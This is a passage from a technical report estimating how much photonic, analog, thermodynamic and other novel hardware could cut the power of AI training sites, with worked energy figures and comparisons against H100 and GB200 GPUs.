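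The size of the saving also depends on the energy assumed for sending each bit. Ding and Diep assume 50 pJ for a bit sent over Nvidia's links inside a server, and 10 pJ for one sent optically. Karfakis and colleagues use 8 pJ for Nvidia's links, though their figure covers only the link, not the separate switch chips. At 8 pJ, the optical network would have no advantage inside a server. Ding and Diep checked their simulator against measured running times for finished models, but not against measured energy or training runs.

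*Opus* (2026) proposes optical switches between servers that redirect light without first turning it into electrical signals. It estimates that they would cut network power 15-fold for clusters of B200 chips and 24-fold for H200s. Even if the network used all the IT power outside the servers, about 12%, a 15-fold cut would give a facility-level multiplier of only 1.13.

Optical links may matter more for future chips that exchange more data. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) compares a design that uses 4.3 pJ per bit with other optical links that use 12 to 13 pJ. For a GPU sending 32 terabits a second, the design would cut link power from about 416 watts to 138.

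### Memory closer to the processor

Moving memory closer to the processor also saves energy. Karfakis and colleagues simulated an A100 with memory stacked directly on top of it. Because the stack is harder to cool, they limited it to 250 watts instead of the usual 400. It still trained a small model 1.17 times as fast as a standard A100, which is about 1.9 times as much work per watt if both chips draw their full limit. The formula would then give a facility-level multiplier of about 1.4.

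Some designs save energy by reducing memory capacity, which makes them poorly suited to training. *RPU* (2026) models a memory for inference that uses 1.45 pJ per bit, compared with 3.44 for current HBM, but has 1/192 of the capacity. In simulations by Karfakis and colleagues, training benefited most from more capacity. Doubling each GPU's memory cut the energy for training a 70-billion-weight model on 64 GPUs by 28%, because the chips no longer had to recalculate activations and could split the model into fewer parts. When the work was divided the same way, doubling the capacity, memory bandwidth or chip speed saved at most 6%.

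### Fewer, faster chips

A chip can become more efficient by drawing less power or by doing more work with the same power, and which it does strongly affects how much energy the site saves. If a new processor draws the same power as an old one but is ten times as fast, the site needs a tenth as many for the same work. It may also need only a tenth as many host processors and server fans, so the facility-level multiplier could approach ten. The energy for moving data would fall only if each bit took less energy to move or the chips moved fewer bits.

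Conventional chips have improved partly by reducing the overhead energy per useful FLOP. Epoch AI's multiplier for servers and networking fell only slightly, from 1.82 for the H100 to 1.74 for the GB200. But each GB200 does much more work, so at 16 bits and equal utilisation the overhead per useful FLOP fell from about 1.6 pJ to 1.0 pJ.

NVIDIA advertises that its next generation, Vera Rubin, can train AI with a quarter as many GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*, each Rubin chip draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,200 for a GB200. If NVIDIA's comparison is with the GB200, the chips' total power would fall by a factor of 2.1 to 2.7 rather than four. The new boards also receive electricity at 50 volts instead of 12, which lowers the current and cuts the losses in that part of the wiring 17-fold.

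Better cooling saves energy inside the server as well. In a stress test for *Cooling Matters* (2025), a liquid-cooled server with eight H100s drew 6.99 kilowatts, while an air-cooled one drew 8.16 kilowatts and ran more slowly. The liquid-cooled server used about 27% less energy per FLOP. The rest of the building offers less room for improvement at the best sites. Google's average PUE was 1.09 in 2025, so perfect cooling and power supplies would save only about 8% of its energy.

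Moderate reductions in facility power are therefore realistic. With a processor ten times as efficient, a fivefold reduction requires the other IT equipment to use about a third of its current power for the same run. A 50-fold reduction would require that equipment to use less than a twentieth of its current power, even if the processor used none.

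## Photonic processors

Photonic processors replace only the arithmetic inside a chip. Even if that arithmetic used no energy, a training site's power would fall by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.9, by the earlier estimates. Some makers advertise energy savings of ten to thirty times, but most of these claims concern an optical circuit on its own or a product not yet on sale.

### Multiplying with light

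A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix). Each output is a sum of products, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The design that Chen, Najafi and colleagues (2026) present in *Light-Bound Transformers* calculates it in three steps:

1. An array of small lasers turns the inputs into light of different brightness, with a separate wavelength for each input.
2. The light passes a row of tiny rings, each of which removes some of one wavelength. A ring that lets through 40% of the light multiplies its input by 0.4.
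3. A detector turns all the light that reaches it into one electric current, which adds up the products.

Brightness can't be negative, so each weight needs two rings, and the circuit subtracts one detector's current from another's. One optical core has 32 wavelengths and 64 light channels, enough for 2,048 multiplications at once. For a larger matrix, the processor works through small blocks and adds up the partial results.

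Other designs use interference. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. The delay determines whether the waves reinforce or cancel each other, which sets how much light leaves through each output. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a whole vector by a matrix as the light passes through. Lenses can do something similar in open space.

Some photonic processors use light for only part of the calculation. Processors from Lightmatter and Lightelligence encode inputs optically but add up the products electronically, according to *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*.

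### What still uses electricity

| Part | What it does | What increases its power use |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Supply the light | Losses in the circuit, inefficient lasers |
| Modulators | Write the inputs onto the light | Higher speed |
| Tuning | Keeps each optical component at the right setting | More components, temperature changes |
| Data converters | Turn digital numbers into analog signals and back | Higher speed and precision |
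| Memory | Stores weights and intermediate results | More data to move |
| Digital electronics | Control the system and do the remaining calculations | More steps that light can't perform |

Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the company's processor has to stabilise roughly a million photonic components individually. Optical processors will probably also need electronic memory for a long time. A chipmaker interviewed for Physics World's *Optical chipmaker focuses on high performance computing* expected them to rely on it for at least the next few decades.

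Lasers also waste energy when the processor waits for data. Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026) point out in *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* that the laser stays on while the rest of the circuit is idle. At 50% utilisation, each result therefore takes twice as much laser energy as at full utilisation. At the 35% typical of training runs on GPUs, each would take almost three times as much.

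### Why larger matrices save energy

An optical circuit for a matrix with N rows and N columns performs N² multiplications, but it needs only N input conversions and N output conversions. Therefore

energy per multiplication = (input conversion + output conversion) ÷ N + light and tuning.

*Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning et al., 2026) models a converter's energy as a fixed amount times 2 to the power of the number of bits. If the fixed amount is 20 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), an 8-bit conversion takes 256 × 20 femtojoules, or about 5 picojoules (pJ), so converting one input and one output takes about 10 pJ. Assuming that light and tuning add 0.05 pJ per multiplication, a circuit that processes 5 billion vectors a second can spend only a quarter of a milliwatt on them for each weight.

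For comparison, an H100 uses about 0.52 pJ per 16-bit FLOP. It uses about half as much per 8-bit FLOP, so an 8-bit multiply-accumulate, which is two FLOPs, also takes about 0.52 pJ.

| Matrix | Conversion per multiplication | With light and tuning | Compared with an H100's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2.5 pJ | 2.55 pJ | 4.9 times as much |
| 64 × 64 | 0.16 pJ | 0.21 pJ | 2.5 times less |
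| 2,048 × 2,048 | 0.005 pJ | 0.055 pJ | 9.5 times less |

With these values, the optical circuit becomes more energy-efficient than the H100 once the matrix has about 21 rows and columns. In the largest matrix, light and tuning take 90% of the energy and conversion uses almost none, so a still larger matrix would hardly improve efficiency.

### What limits the size

Light weakens as it passes through a circuit, and each loss of 10 decibels (dB) leaves a tenth of the light. Jahannia and colleagues put the loss at 0.2 to 0.5 dB per interferometer. Splitting one input among N outputs also gives each output only 1/N of the light, a loss of 6 dB for four outputs and 12 dB for 16.

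In a 16 × 16 mesh, the components lose about 6.5 dB. Sharing each input's light among the detectors adds 12 dB, for a total of 18.5 dB, so only 1.4% of an input's light reaches each detector. Jahannia and colleagues consider 15 to 20 dB the practical limit without on-chip amplifiers. If component losses grow in proportion to the number of stages, a 32 × 32 mesh would lose 28 dB in total. Each input would then need about nine times as much laser light, while conversion energy per multiplication would only halve.

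They therefore limit each optical unit to 4 × 4 and connect many of them. They also cite an earlier analysis that found an upper limit of tens of rows and columns, even under optimistic assumptions. That limit is not far above the break-even size in the example.

Sending light through open space avoids the long chain of components. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* advertises a lens-based processor for matrices of up to 2,048 × 2,048. With matrices this large, signal conversion takes little energy per operation, but the processor still needs fast enough modulators and detectors to compete with a GPU.

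### Training changes the weights

The energy formula applies once the weights are in place. Loading them takes N² settings, so the processor has to run many input vectors through each set of weights. Jahannia and colleagues give 1 to 10 microseconds for a heat-tuned component to settle. At 5 billion vectors a second, the processor could have handled 50,000 vectors during a 10-microsecond wait. To keep waiting below 10% of the time, it would have to use each set of weights for more than 450,000 vectors, or about 90 microseconds.

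Large training runs process enough tokens between weight updates to make this possible, but memory then has to hold the intermediate results for all those tokens. Components that keep their setting without power would save tuning energy, but they wear out. Jahannia and colleagues put the life of one common type, phase-change material, at 10⁶ to 10⁸ changes. At one change every 100 microseconds, even a component that survived 10⁸ changes would last less than three hours.

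Some multiplications have no fixed weights. In attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others, both matrices change with the input. The same is true in training when calculating how much to adjust each weight. Zhu and colleagues conclude that interferometer meshes can't handle attention, because just calculating the settings for a 12 × 12 matrix takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

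### Lightmatter, Lumai and Q.ANT

Published efficiency figures for photonic hardware vary enormously. In *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware*, Natalino, Li and colleagues (2024) found some analog and photonic devices that seemed 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as GPUs, but warned that several of these results came from small or partial demonstrations or were projections. The table therefore separates figures for the circuit, the chip and the whole server, in trillions of operations per second per watt.

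| System | Circuit | Chip or card | Whole server |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| Lightmatter, 16-bit | Not published | 0.82 | Not published |
| Lumai Iris Nova | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Lumai's next servers, 4- or 8-bit | Not published | Not published | Up to 100 (target) |
| Q.ANT, second generation | 13 (8-bit) | 0.00005 | Not published |

Lightmatter's processor is the best documented of the three. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. If the 78 watts exclude the lasers' electricity, and the lasers turn a fifth of that electricity into light, the total is 86 watts and the efficiency drops from 0.84 to 0.76 trillion operations per joule.

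The processor ran standard image, language and game-playing models without retraining, at close to the accuracy of a 32-bit digital computer, which is a real achievement for analog hardware. In *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, Dumé (2025) reports that the processor matches existing electronic chips in raw performance, but these can't include the best AI chips, because an H100 is about 15 times as fast and 1.7 times as efficient.

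Lightmatter fits up to eight of its photonic processors into a server with two ordinary Intel processors, but gives no wattage for the server. The company now concentrates on optical links between chips, which it calls the problem to solve today. It acknowledges that moving data would limit efficiency even if computing took almost no energy.

Lumai has demonstrated the largest models. Its *A first for optical compute* (2026) announced that the Iris Nova server runs Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights in real time. This is inference, and Lumai recommends the server mainly for the first stage, in which a model reads the user's text. The company claims energy savings of "up to 90%" but doesn't say how much power the server draws or what it was compared with. The figure of 100 trillion operations per watt is for the next servers in the series, Aura and Tetra. Lumai also promises 10¹⁸ operations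 a second within 10 kilowatts, which is the same ratio.

The energy efficiency of a photonic circuit can reveal little about that of the whole machine, as claims by the German company Q.ANT show. Q.ANT compares 76 femtojoules for its 8-bit optical operation with 2,300 for conventional electronics, a ratio of 30. The electronic figure is high, since an H100 uses about 520 femtojoules even for a 16-bit FLOP. In *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026), Q.ANT promises up to 30 times the energy efficiency "per application", but in a press release carried by The Quantum Insider as *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI on Photonic Hardware* (2026), it describes the same number as a target "at the photonic circuit level".

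The complete card performs 8 billion operations a second and draws 150 watts. That is about 19,000 pJ per operation, almost 250,000 times the circuit figure. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.4 billion cards and 217 GW, even if every card worked at full speed. Q.ANT aims for 100 trillion operations a second by 2028. A card that reached that speed at 150 watts would be about half as efficient as an H100.

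Q.ANT also reports a sixfold energy saving in tests at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. Those tests covered only Q.ANT's first- and second-generation processors, so they don't show a saving over GPUs. The company makes its optical chips outside the usual AI supply chain, on a converted production line at the German institute IMS CHIPS.

### Training with scattered light

The largest optical training experiment used a different kind of machine to train a language model with 1.07 billion weights (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024, *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*). Carron (2026), a co-author, announced in May that the work had appeared in the journal PNAS.

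Training normally uses backpropagation, which passes the error in a model's output back through the layers one at a time, multiplying it by each layer's weights. Direct feedback alignment instead multiplies the output error by a fixed random matrix and sends the result to all the layers at once. This works because the model's weights gradually adapt until the random feedback becomes useful.

A piece of cloudy material can supply the numbers in a random matrix, because nobody needs to choose or know them. Tiny mirrors encode the error in a laser beam, the material scatters the light, and a camera records the pattern. The mirrors can only be on or off, so the system first rounds each error value to −1, 0 or 1.

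The optics performed only this random multiplication. The GPU still ran the model forward, calculated the output error, used backpropagation within each block of layers and updated the weights. About 330 million of the weights received the optical signal directly.

In a language-model experiment, Wang and colleagues' device performed 6 billion operations a second, 250,000 times fewer than its reported top speed of 1,500 trillion. The top speed applies to a matrix with about a million inputs and two million outputs, which the device can process 340 times a second. The language model needed only about 1,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, and each complete result also took four passes. The device's top speed on less than 30 watts makes it look about 35 times as efficient as an H100, but Wang and colleagues warn against comparing that speed with that of electronic chips.

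The 30 watts cover the optical unit: the laser, mirrors, camera, control electronics and temperature control. The unit drew 27 watts at the wall socket. The computer with the GPU drew another 474 watts on average during training, and 77 watts while it waited for the optics.

Training the language model with the optical unit took about 20 hours, compared with two hours for backpropagation on the GPU alone. At 474 watts, the two-hour run would use 0.95 kilowatt-hours. The 20-hour run would have used 2.1 kilowatt-hours even if the computer had only idled alongside the optical unit. The model could process only 24 tokens at a time, and its dialogue lacked logical connections.

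Optics did better on a simpler type of network with 100 layers of 4,200 artificial neurons each. Wang and colleagues measured the electricity for the whole system:

| Training method | Energy per training example |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation on the GPU | 26.1 joules |
| Direct feedback alignment on the GPU | 21.6 joules |
| Direct feedback alignment with optics | 19.6 joules |

The whole system used 25% less energy than backpropagation, but most of the saving came from the algorithm, and the optics reduced energy use by only 9%. These figures compare energy use over a fixed number of training steps, not the energy needed to reach a given quality. Wang and colleagues note that direct feedback alignment generally does worse than backpropagation for the same amount of GPU compute.

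Ordinary training takes six FLOP per weight per token: two to run the model forward, two to pass the error back and two to calculate the weight adjustments. Direct feedback alignment replaces only the error step. Even if the optics used no energy and the model lost no quality, the energy for computing would fall by at most a third, for a multiplier of 1.5. The loss of quality is not unique to this method. *Training of physical neural networks* reports that no training method for analog hardware has yet matched backpropagation on large models.

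### Simulations of complete processors

Zhu and colleagues simulated three optical designs, including their lasers, converters and memory. Each had eight 8 × 8 cores, 12 wavelengths and 8-bit precision, and ran at 5 GHz. Converting and modulating signals used more energy than either the lasers or data movement, and larger cores improved efficiency, as the formula predicts.

Zhu and colleagues found one design to be more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. It uses fast modulators for both matrices, so it can also run attention, and it reuses each signal many times to reduce the number of conversions. This is the best evidence that a photonic processor could be more efficient than a current GPU even when the energy used by its converters and memory is included. But the text gives no ratio, and the result comes from small test calculations, not from a built machine or a training run. Real components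 may also be less precise than assumed. The rings that Chen and colleagues fabricated support only 4 bits.

Jahannia and colleagues simulated systems of up to 1,024 optical units running image-recognition and game-playing models. Arranging the units in a square instead of a line improved utilisation by up to six times and cut memory accesses by more than 40%. The simulation simplifies the memory and the links between units, so it can't show how much energy a whole machine would use.

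### The multiplier for a whole site

These results imply very different facility-level multipliers. The estimate for Lightmatter assumes that chips take 55% of IT power, as at an H100 site, and that everything else uses the same energy per operation.

| Basis | Facility-level multiplier |
|---|---|
| Lightmatter's chip in place of the H100 | 0.7× |
| Optical training, measured on one computer | 1.3×, of which optics contribute 1.1× |
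| Free arithmetic with everything else unchanged | 1.2–1.9× |
| Lumai's next servers, if they meet their target and can train | About 7× |

The best-supported estimate is that photonic processors are about as energy-efficient as electronic chips, so they would save no energy. Lightmatter's chip would raise a site's power by roughly 40%. The optical training result comes from a single computer and an unusual kind of network. For a 10²⁶ FLOP training run to fall to the satellite detection floor, photonic processors would need to be 5 times as energy-efficient as H100s, or 2.1 times as energy-efficient as GB200s running at 8-bit precision.

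Only Lumai's target would clearly be enough. A GB200 server performs about 2.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, so a server that met Lumai's target of 100 trillion would be 37 times as efficient. If the network outside the servers still took 12% of the original IT power, the site's multiplier would be about 7, and a 21 MW run would need 3 MW. This assumes that servers designed for inference could also train, with the same utilisation as GPUs and enough memory for gradients and optimiser state. Lumai says its technology has been deployed by the Scaling Inference Lab of ARIA, a British government research agency. Independent measurements of a whole server may therefore follow, though only for inference.

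## Analog electronic processors

Analog electronic processors need data converters, as photonic processors do, but they also store the weights in the circuit that does the multiplying. This can save a lot of energy when running a trained model. It saves much less in training, where a digital processor usually still has to compute the weight updates.

### How a crossbar multiplies

The basic circuit is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, each cell multiplies its row's voltage by its conductance, and the resulting currents add up in the column wires. Suppose three cells in a column have conductances of 10, 30 and 20 microsiemens, and their rows carry 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 volts. The column current is

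(10 × 0.2) + (30 × 0.1) + (20 × 0.3) = 11 microamperes,

which is the sum of the three products. A grid of 512 × 512 cells performs 262,144 multiplications in one read. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often give each weight two cells and subtract one current from the other.

The multiplication itself takes very little energy. A cell of 10 microsiemens at 0.2 volts uses 4 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) in a 10-nanosecond read, while an H100 uses about 520 femtojoules to multiply and add two 8-bit numbers. Complete chips keep part of this advantage. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one analog processor that performs 30 trillion operations per second per watt and another that exceeds 210 trillion. An H100 is rated at 2.8 trillion with 8-bit numbers. But neither analog chip is a data-centre processor for training,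 and they may use numbers shorter than 8 bits.

### Weight traffic

A crossbar computes with its weights in the cells that store them, so it doesn't have to fetch them from memory. This saves the most energy when a model generates text for one user, because a digital chip then has to fetch every weight for each new token.

Training has less energy to save, because a digital chip fetches a weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens. In the earlier example of a large matrix multiplication on a B200, all data movement used only 17.9% of the chip's energy. Removing all of it would give a chip-level multiplier of 1.2, but a crossbar wouldn't do that, because the inputs and results still have to travel between arrays.

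Attention doesn't suit crossbars, because it has no fixed weights to store. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that digital calculation and data conversion can dominate a system's energy use if only part of the model runs in crossbars. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) gives an example in which crossbars handle 829 billion operations and digital circuits handle 69 billion. The digital circuits do only 8% of the operations but use more energy than the crossbars, so eliminating the crossbars' energy use would cut the total by less than half.

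### The energy cost of precision

A converter has to tell neighbouring signal levels apart despite thermal noise, the random motion of electrons in the circuit. It typically holds the signal as a voltage on a small capacitor. The mean square of the noise voltage is kT ÷ C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. A converter with n bits divides its voltage range V into 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit halves the step. The noise voltage must then halve too, which takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy to charge it. If the noise may be as large as the unavoidable rounding error, the minimum is

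energy per conversion ≈ 12 × kT × 4ⁿ.

At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum energy is therefore 0.003 picojoules (pJ) for 8 bits and 0.8 pJ for 12 bits, a 256-fold difference.

Real converters use much more energy. In the model that Zhu and colleagues apply to photonic processors, an 8-bit conversion takes 5 pJ and each additional bit only doubles the energy, which is reasonable where other circuitry uses more energy than noise control does. A converter already limited by noise at 8 bits would follow the steeper rule. The table shows both cases for a crossbar with 512 rows, where each output conversion serves 512 multiplications.

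| Output converter | 8-bit conversion | 12-bit conversion | Per multiplication at 8 bits | Per multiplication at 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy doubles with each bit | 5 pJ | 82 pJ | 0.01 pJ | 0.16 pJ |
| Energy quadruples with each bit | 5 pJ | 1,300 pJ | 0.01 pJ | 2.6 pJ |

An H100 uses about 1 pJ to multiply and add 16-bit numbers. The converters between analog and digital signals hardly reduce an analog processor's energy advantage at 8 bits, but at 12 bits they could eliminate it.

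In a larger crossbar, each conversion covers more multiplications, but this saves energy only up to a point. Doubling the number of rows doubles the largest possible sum, so the converter needs one more bit to keep the same step size. If noise limits the converter, that bit quadruples its energy per conversion while the number of multiplications only doubles. Designers avoid this by accepting coarser results, which often work well enough for running neural networks but work less well for training them.

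*SMART-AIMC* found that energy use rises more than proportionally with the number of bits, and that almost all of the increase comes from the output converters. It therefore gives more bits only to the parts of the model that need them. Precision also counts as a resource in theory. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), the precision an analog computer must maintain corresponds to the memory a digital computer needs.

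### What training adds

The forward pass, the backward pass that sends the error back through the layers, and the gradient calculation each take about a third of the FLOP used in training.

A crossbar can do the backward pass with the same cells it uses for the forward pass. The chip applies the error as voltages on the columns and reads the currents on the rows. This avoids a second copy of the weights but requires another full set of conversions between digital and analog signals.

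The gradient is harder to calculate in analog hardware. Some designs calculate it inside the crossbar by sending pulses along the rows and columns at once, so that a cell changes only where two pulses overlap. Memory cells respond unevenly to these pulses, and the errors build up. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues argue in *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) that this calculation should stay digital. A gradient is the sum of many contributions that nearly cancel, such as +10.0 and −9.9, so a small rounding error in either can exceed their sum of 0.1. In a test on a small digital language model, 8-bit weights did almost no harm, while 8-bit gradients badly impaired training. Frontier developers do train with 8-bit numbers, but they normally add up the results at higher precision. If the gradient stays digital, crossbars can do at most two thirds of the arithmetic.

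#### Writing the weights

The energy used to change the cells depends on how often they are written. Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, used pulses of 90 microamperes lasting 50 nanoseconds, which take 4.5 pJ for each volt across the cell. An H100 uses about 3 pJ for the six FLOP that one weight needs per token, so a write after every token would use more energy than the arithmetic for that token. Nandakumar and colleagues therefore added up each weight's changes in digital memory and sent a pulse only when the total was large enough for the cell to register. This cut writes more than a thousandfold.

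Training a large language model updates each weight only once per step, after perhaps a million tokens. The arithmetic for each weight takes about 3 million pJ per step, and even twenty write attempts would add almost nothing to that energy.

Larger batches don't reduce the energy needed to calculate gradients digitally, because the calculation has to cover every token. Li and colleagues compare how much energy it takes to train a small network on one image using digital gradients or using their own method, which does the updates in several crossbars. Each extra crossbar corrects errors left by the others.

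| Energy per image | Digital gradients | Four crossbars | Eight crossbars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 62 nJ | 13 nJ | 13 nJ |
| Forward and backward passes | 21 nJ | 38 nJ | 76 nJ |
| Total | 83 nJ | 51 nJ | 88 nJ |

With digital gradients, updates take three quarters of the energy. Arithmetic and memory access probably use most of that, since the pulses account for less than 1% of the update time in a similar example. Using four crossbars saves energy but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a larger network with very coarse cells classified 63% of images correctly with four crossbars, 70% with eight, and 70% with digital gradients. Li and colleagues' method would therefore need about as much energy as the digital method to match its accuracy. They assume that the crossbars share no converters, so a design with shared converters could use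 less.

#### Drift and digital copies

After each write, the conductance of phase-change memory, the type IBM used, falls as a small negative power of the elapsed time. With an exponent of −0.05, a cell loses about a third of its conductance between one second and one hour. The chip must then correct its readings or rewrite the cell, which takes extra energy. A cell's conductance can be raised gradually but not lowered gradually, so each weight needs one cell for increases and another for decreases, and both eventually reach their maximum. Nandakumar and colleagues checked for cells at their maximum after every 100 images and reprogrammed them. According to Natalino and colleagues, training on analog hardware normally also requires lengthy calibration and extra monitoring.

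Other memory types have different weaknesses. Li and colleagues report that training usually needs at least 256 distinct conductance levels to match digital results.

| Memory type | Distinct levels | Established manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory | 200 | Yes |
| Resistive memory (ReRAM) | 4–50 | Yes |
| Electrochemical memory (ECRAM) | 1,000–7,100 | No |

Digital memory makes up for the precision the crossbar lacks. In Wu and colleagues' design, it holds the part of each update that is too small to write to the crossbar, along with the gradients and the optimiser state. Training is usually counted as needing 16 bytes per weight. If the unwritten part takes as much space as the precise copy it replaces, only the 2-byte working copy moves into the crossbar and the other 14 bytes stay in digital memory. An analog training site would therefore need almost as much digital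 memory as a GPU site.

### In-memory training experiments

| Experiment | Weights | Analog hardware | Result | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nandakumar and colleagues | 198,760 | Physical memory cells | 97.73% of handwritten digits correct | Calculated |
| Li and colleagues | About 21 million, partly in crossbars | Simulated | 70% on CIFAR-100, as with digital gradients | Calculated for a smaller network |
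| Wu and colleagues | 123.6 million | Simulated | Slightly worse than digital training | Not calculated |

Nandakumar and colleagues, mostly at IBM, stored their network in 397,520 phase-change cells on a real chip. Its accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary software. In the main experiment, the chip only stored and updated the weights. The researchers read out the conductances and did the multiplications elsewhere. In a separate check, they used voltages that varied with the data and got nearly the same accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that a network can be trained on imprecise cells, but it doesn't show how much energy a complete machine would use.

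They claim a 172-fold energy improvement over a digital design, based on a system-level calculation. The digital design used 32-bit numbers, which large training runs rarely use for most of their arithmetic. Li and colleagues give 83 nanojoules per image for a design of this kind with the same network, or about 0.1 pJ per FLOP. If that is the design behind the 172-fold claim, the digital one needed about 18 pJ per FLOP. An H100 at 35% utilisation needs 2 pJ, so the analog design's gain over an H100 would be about 19-fold. Even this comparison favours the analog design, because such a small network doesn't need the external memory or fast links that an H100's power budget covers.

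Wu and colleagues list published training experiments in which analog memory held all the main weights. The largest on physical hardware dates from 2018 and had 205,000 weights. Two physical experiments from 2025 had only 900 and 16.

Wu and colleagues' own simulation is the strongest evidence that analog training could work for language models. They trained five transformers from scratch, the largest on 2.4 billion tokens, and modelled noise, uneven writes and limited converters using measurements of real ECRAM cells. As the models grew, the prediction error fell almost as fast as in digital training, but it remained higher at every size. The main results come from a single run per model.

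Making up that difference in quality would use some of the energy saved. In one comparison, the error was 4.87 with analog training and 4.55 with digital. Given how error fell with model size, closing this gap would take a model about 34% larger. Training data should grow in proportion to the model, so compute would rise by a factor of about 1.8.

The simulation also assumes 16-bit input converters. By Zhu and colleagues' rule, one such conversion takes 1,300 pJ, or 1.7 pJ per multiplication when 768 columns share it. Those 1.7 pJ exceed the roughly 1 pJ an H100 needs for the same operation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model converter energy and that their results don't establish an efficiency advantage.

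### Thermodynamic chips

The largest efficiency claims come from companies developing thermodynamic chips, which use electrical noise in their calculations. Many generative models draw random samples from a probability distribution. A digital chip has to calculate the random numbers, but a thermodynamic chip has noisy circuits that produce them directly, and the connections between the circuits determine which combinations are likely.

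The American company Extropic estimates that its proposed computer could generate images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. According to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, the estimate compares energy per generated sample with that of GPU-based models on a simple image benchmark. It therefore covers running a small trained model and doesn't cover training a large one. The figure is also a projection, because no one has measured the full machine, including its host computer, memory and converters, on that benchmark.

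Extropic has built some hardware. In Extropic's *thermodynamic computing from zero to one*, the company reports that it has made circuits that draw samples using "orders of magnitude less energy" than the state of the art, and a development platform that some partners have tested. Other work is at an earlier stage:

- *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes a working machine from Normal Computing with eight connected cells.
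- *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) turns noise into structured images, but in a digital simulation of the hardware.

A 10,000-fold reduction in power would cut a 50 MW site to 5 kW if it applied to everything inside. If it applied only to the chips at an H100 site, and cooling shrank in proportion, the site would still draw about 22 MW. Both figures assume that the new chips could do the work of training. Frontier language models are transformers, which spend most of their energy on matrix multiplication, so developers would first have to find a different type of model that suits sampling hardware and performs as well.

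### From the crossbar to the facility

If the gradient calculation stays digital, a simple upper limit follows. Chips take about 57.5% of IT power at a GB200 site. Suppose crossbars did the forward and backward passes with no energy at all, including data movement, and the rest of the IT equipment stayed the same. Two thirds of the chips' power would disappear, and the multiplier would be

1 ÷ (1 − 0.575 × 2/3) ≈ 1.6.

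| Assumption | Facility-level multiplier |
|---|---|
| Free forward and backward arithmetic, H100 estimate | 1.1× |
| Free forward and backward arithmetic, B200 estimate | 1.5× |
| Free data movement in those passes as well | 1.6× |
| Rest of the site also shrinks to a third | 3× |

The evidence supports a power reduction factor of about 1 to 1.6, and the upper end leaves out converters, drift correction and any loss of quality. A 10²⁶ FLOP run that takes 21 MW on GB200 chips would therefore take at least 13 MW on analog processors, slightly above the usual floor for satellite detection. A factor of 3 would bring the run down to 7 MW, but the host computers, network and digital memory would have to use less power along with the digital arithmetic, and Wu and colleagues' design keeps most of that memory.

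Analog hardware might save more energy when running finished models than when training them. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes processors with permanently fixed weights. Removing the ability to reprogram them could make them denser and more efficient, but they could not be used for training. Most studies of large language models on analog hardware have dealt with finished models, and *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that earlier work used models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

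Storage density is not the main obstacle to larger models. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) reports an analog flash memory that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a trillion weights would fit on about 0.2 square metres of silicon, or roughly 256 chips the size of an H100. But flash cells wear out after a limited number of writes, so they are poorly suited to training.

IBM's phase-change chip used 90-nanometre technology, which is more than twenty years old, so analog processors could be made in plants that inspectors don't monitor.

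Analog training is still far below frontier scale. Llama 3 405B has about 2 million times as many weights as the largest network trained with physical analog memory, and 3,300 times as many as the largest simulated one. The gap in training compute is wider. A 10²⁶ FLOP run is 56 million times larger than the run for Wu and colleagues' largest model, which took about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, an amount a single H100 could complete in an hour and a half.

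## Superconducting computers and their cooling plants

Superconducting processors calculate digitally, so they avoid the data converters and imprecise memory cells that limit analog hardware. But the refrigerator that keeps their circuits at about 4 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) uses hundreds of watts of electricity for every watt of heat it removes. The refrigerator is also large and unusual, so it could reveal a site that drew little power.

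### Switching with single pulses

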